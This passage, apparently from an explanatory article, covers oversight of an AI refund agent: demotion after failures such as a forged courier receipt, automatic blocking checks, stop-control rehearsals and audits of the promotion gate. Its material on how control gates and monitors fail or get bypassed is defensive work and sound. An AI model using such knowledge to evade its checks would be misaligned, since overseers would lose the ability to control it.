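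The November incidents suggest that the changes after June didn't cover every kind of closure. Potter notes that safety problems had now halted Waymo's freeway rides in California twice in 2026. A system returning from demotion should therefore have to pass both the ordinary test and one built around many variations of the failure that led to its demotion. If the refund agent loses its permissions over one forged courier receipt, it should have to reject many variations of that forgery to regain them.

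### Making demotion possible

Automatic demotion, with promotion only by hand, protects the retailer only if the earlier stage is safer than the current one. When Claude Code's automatic check has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking its user for approval. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automatic check did. A pause after repeated blocks may make users more attentive than the testers were, but that isn't a safe assumption. In approval mode, the refund agent should keep its blocking risk gate, so that the reviewer adds to that check instead of replacing it.

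Demoting an agent also requires people to take over its work. If a claim takes a person six minutes, 9,600 claims a month take 960 hours, which is the work of about six full-time staff. A retailer that has kept only two can handle a third of the claims, and 6,400 customers a month will wait. Its managers will hesitate to demote the agent even when they have good reason to. The retailer can keep more trained staff, arrange for temporary help or plan to postpone the less urgent claims, but it has to choose before a demotion.

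A rehearsal shows whether the choice works. Once a quarter, someone should use the stop control without warning the team and leave the agent off for several hours. The retailer can time how long payments take to stop, check that none goes through afterwards and measure how fast the queue grows. The first rehearsal will probably go badly, so the retailer should not hold it in December.

### The gate's own record

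The gate needs monitoring, just as the agent does. Each quarter, someone outside the team should report how many candidates the gate refused, how often a manager overrode it and how old the oldest open exception is. If an exception meant to last 72 hours is still open after 90 days, automatic expiry has failed. Overrides that caused no trouble should get the same attention as those that did, because a run of lucky ones makes bypassing the gate seem normal.

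If a gate passes every candidate, the candidates may be good or the tests may be weak. If one in five candidates deserved to fail and the gate worked, there would be only about a 1% chance of 20 passes in a row. To check the gate, the retailer can submit an old version with a known fault under a new name and see whether the gate stops it, just as it plants errors for reviewers.

The gate can also become too strict. Qin and colleagues ran their gate at three levels of strictness. It stopped every faulty upgrade at all three, but it also appears to have rejected 54% to 64% of the harmless ones. The paper labels these figures a false-accept rate, but its text describes rejected harmless upgrades, and a gate that stopped every faulty upgrade can't have accepted half of them. The retailer should therefore also occasionally submit a version it knows to be good. If the gate keeps rejecting such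 versions, the retailer should switch to a longer test that allows a few errors.
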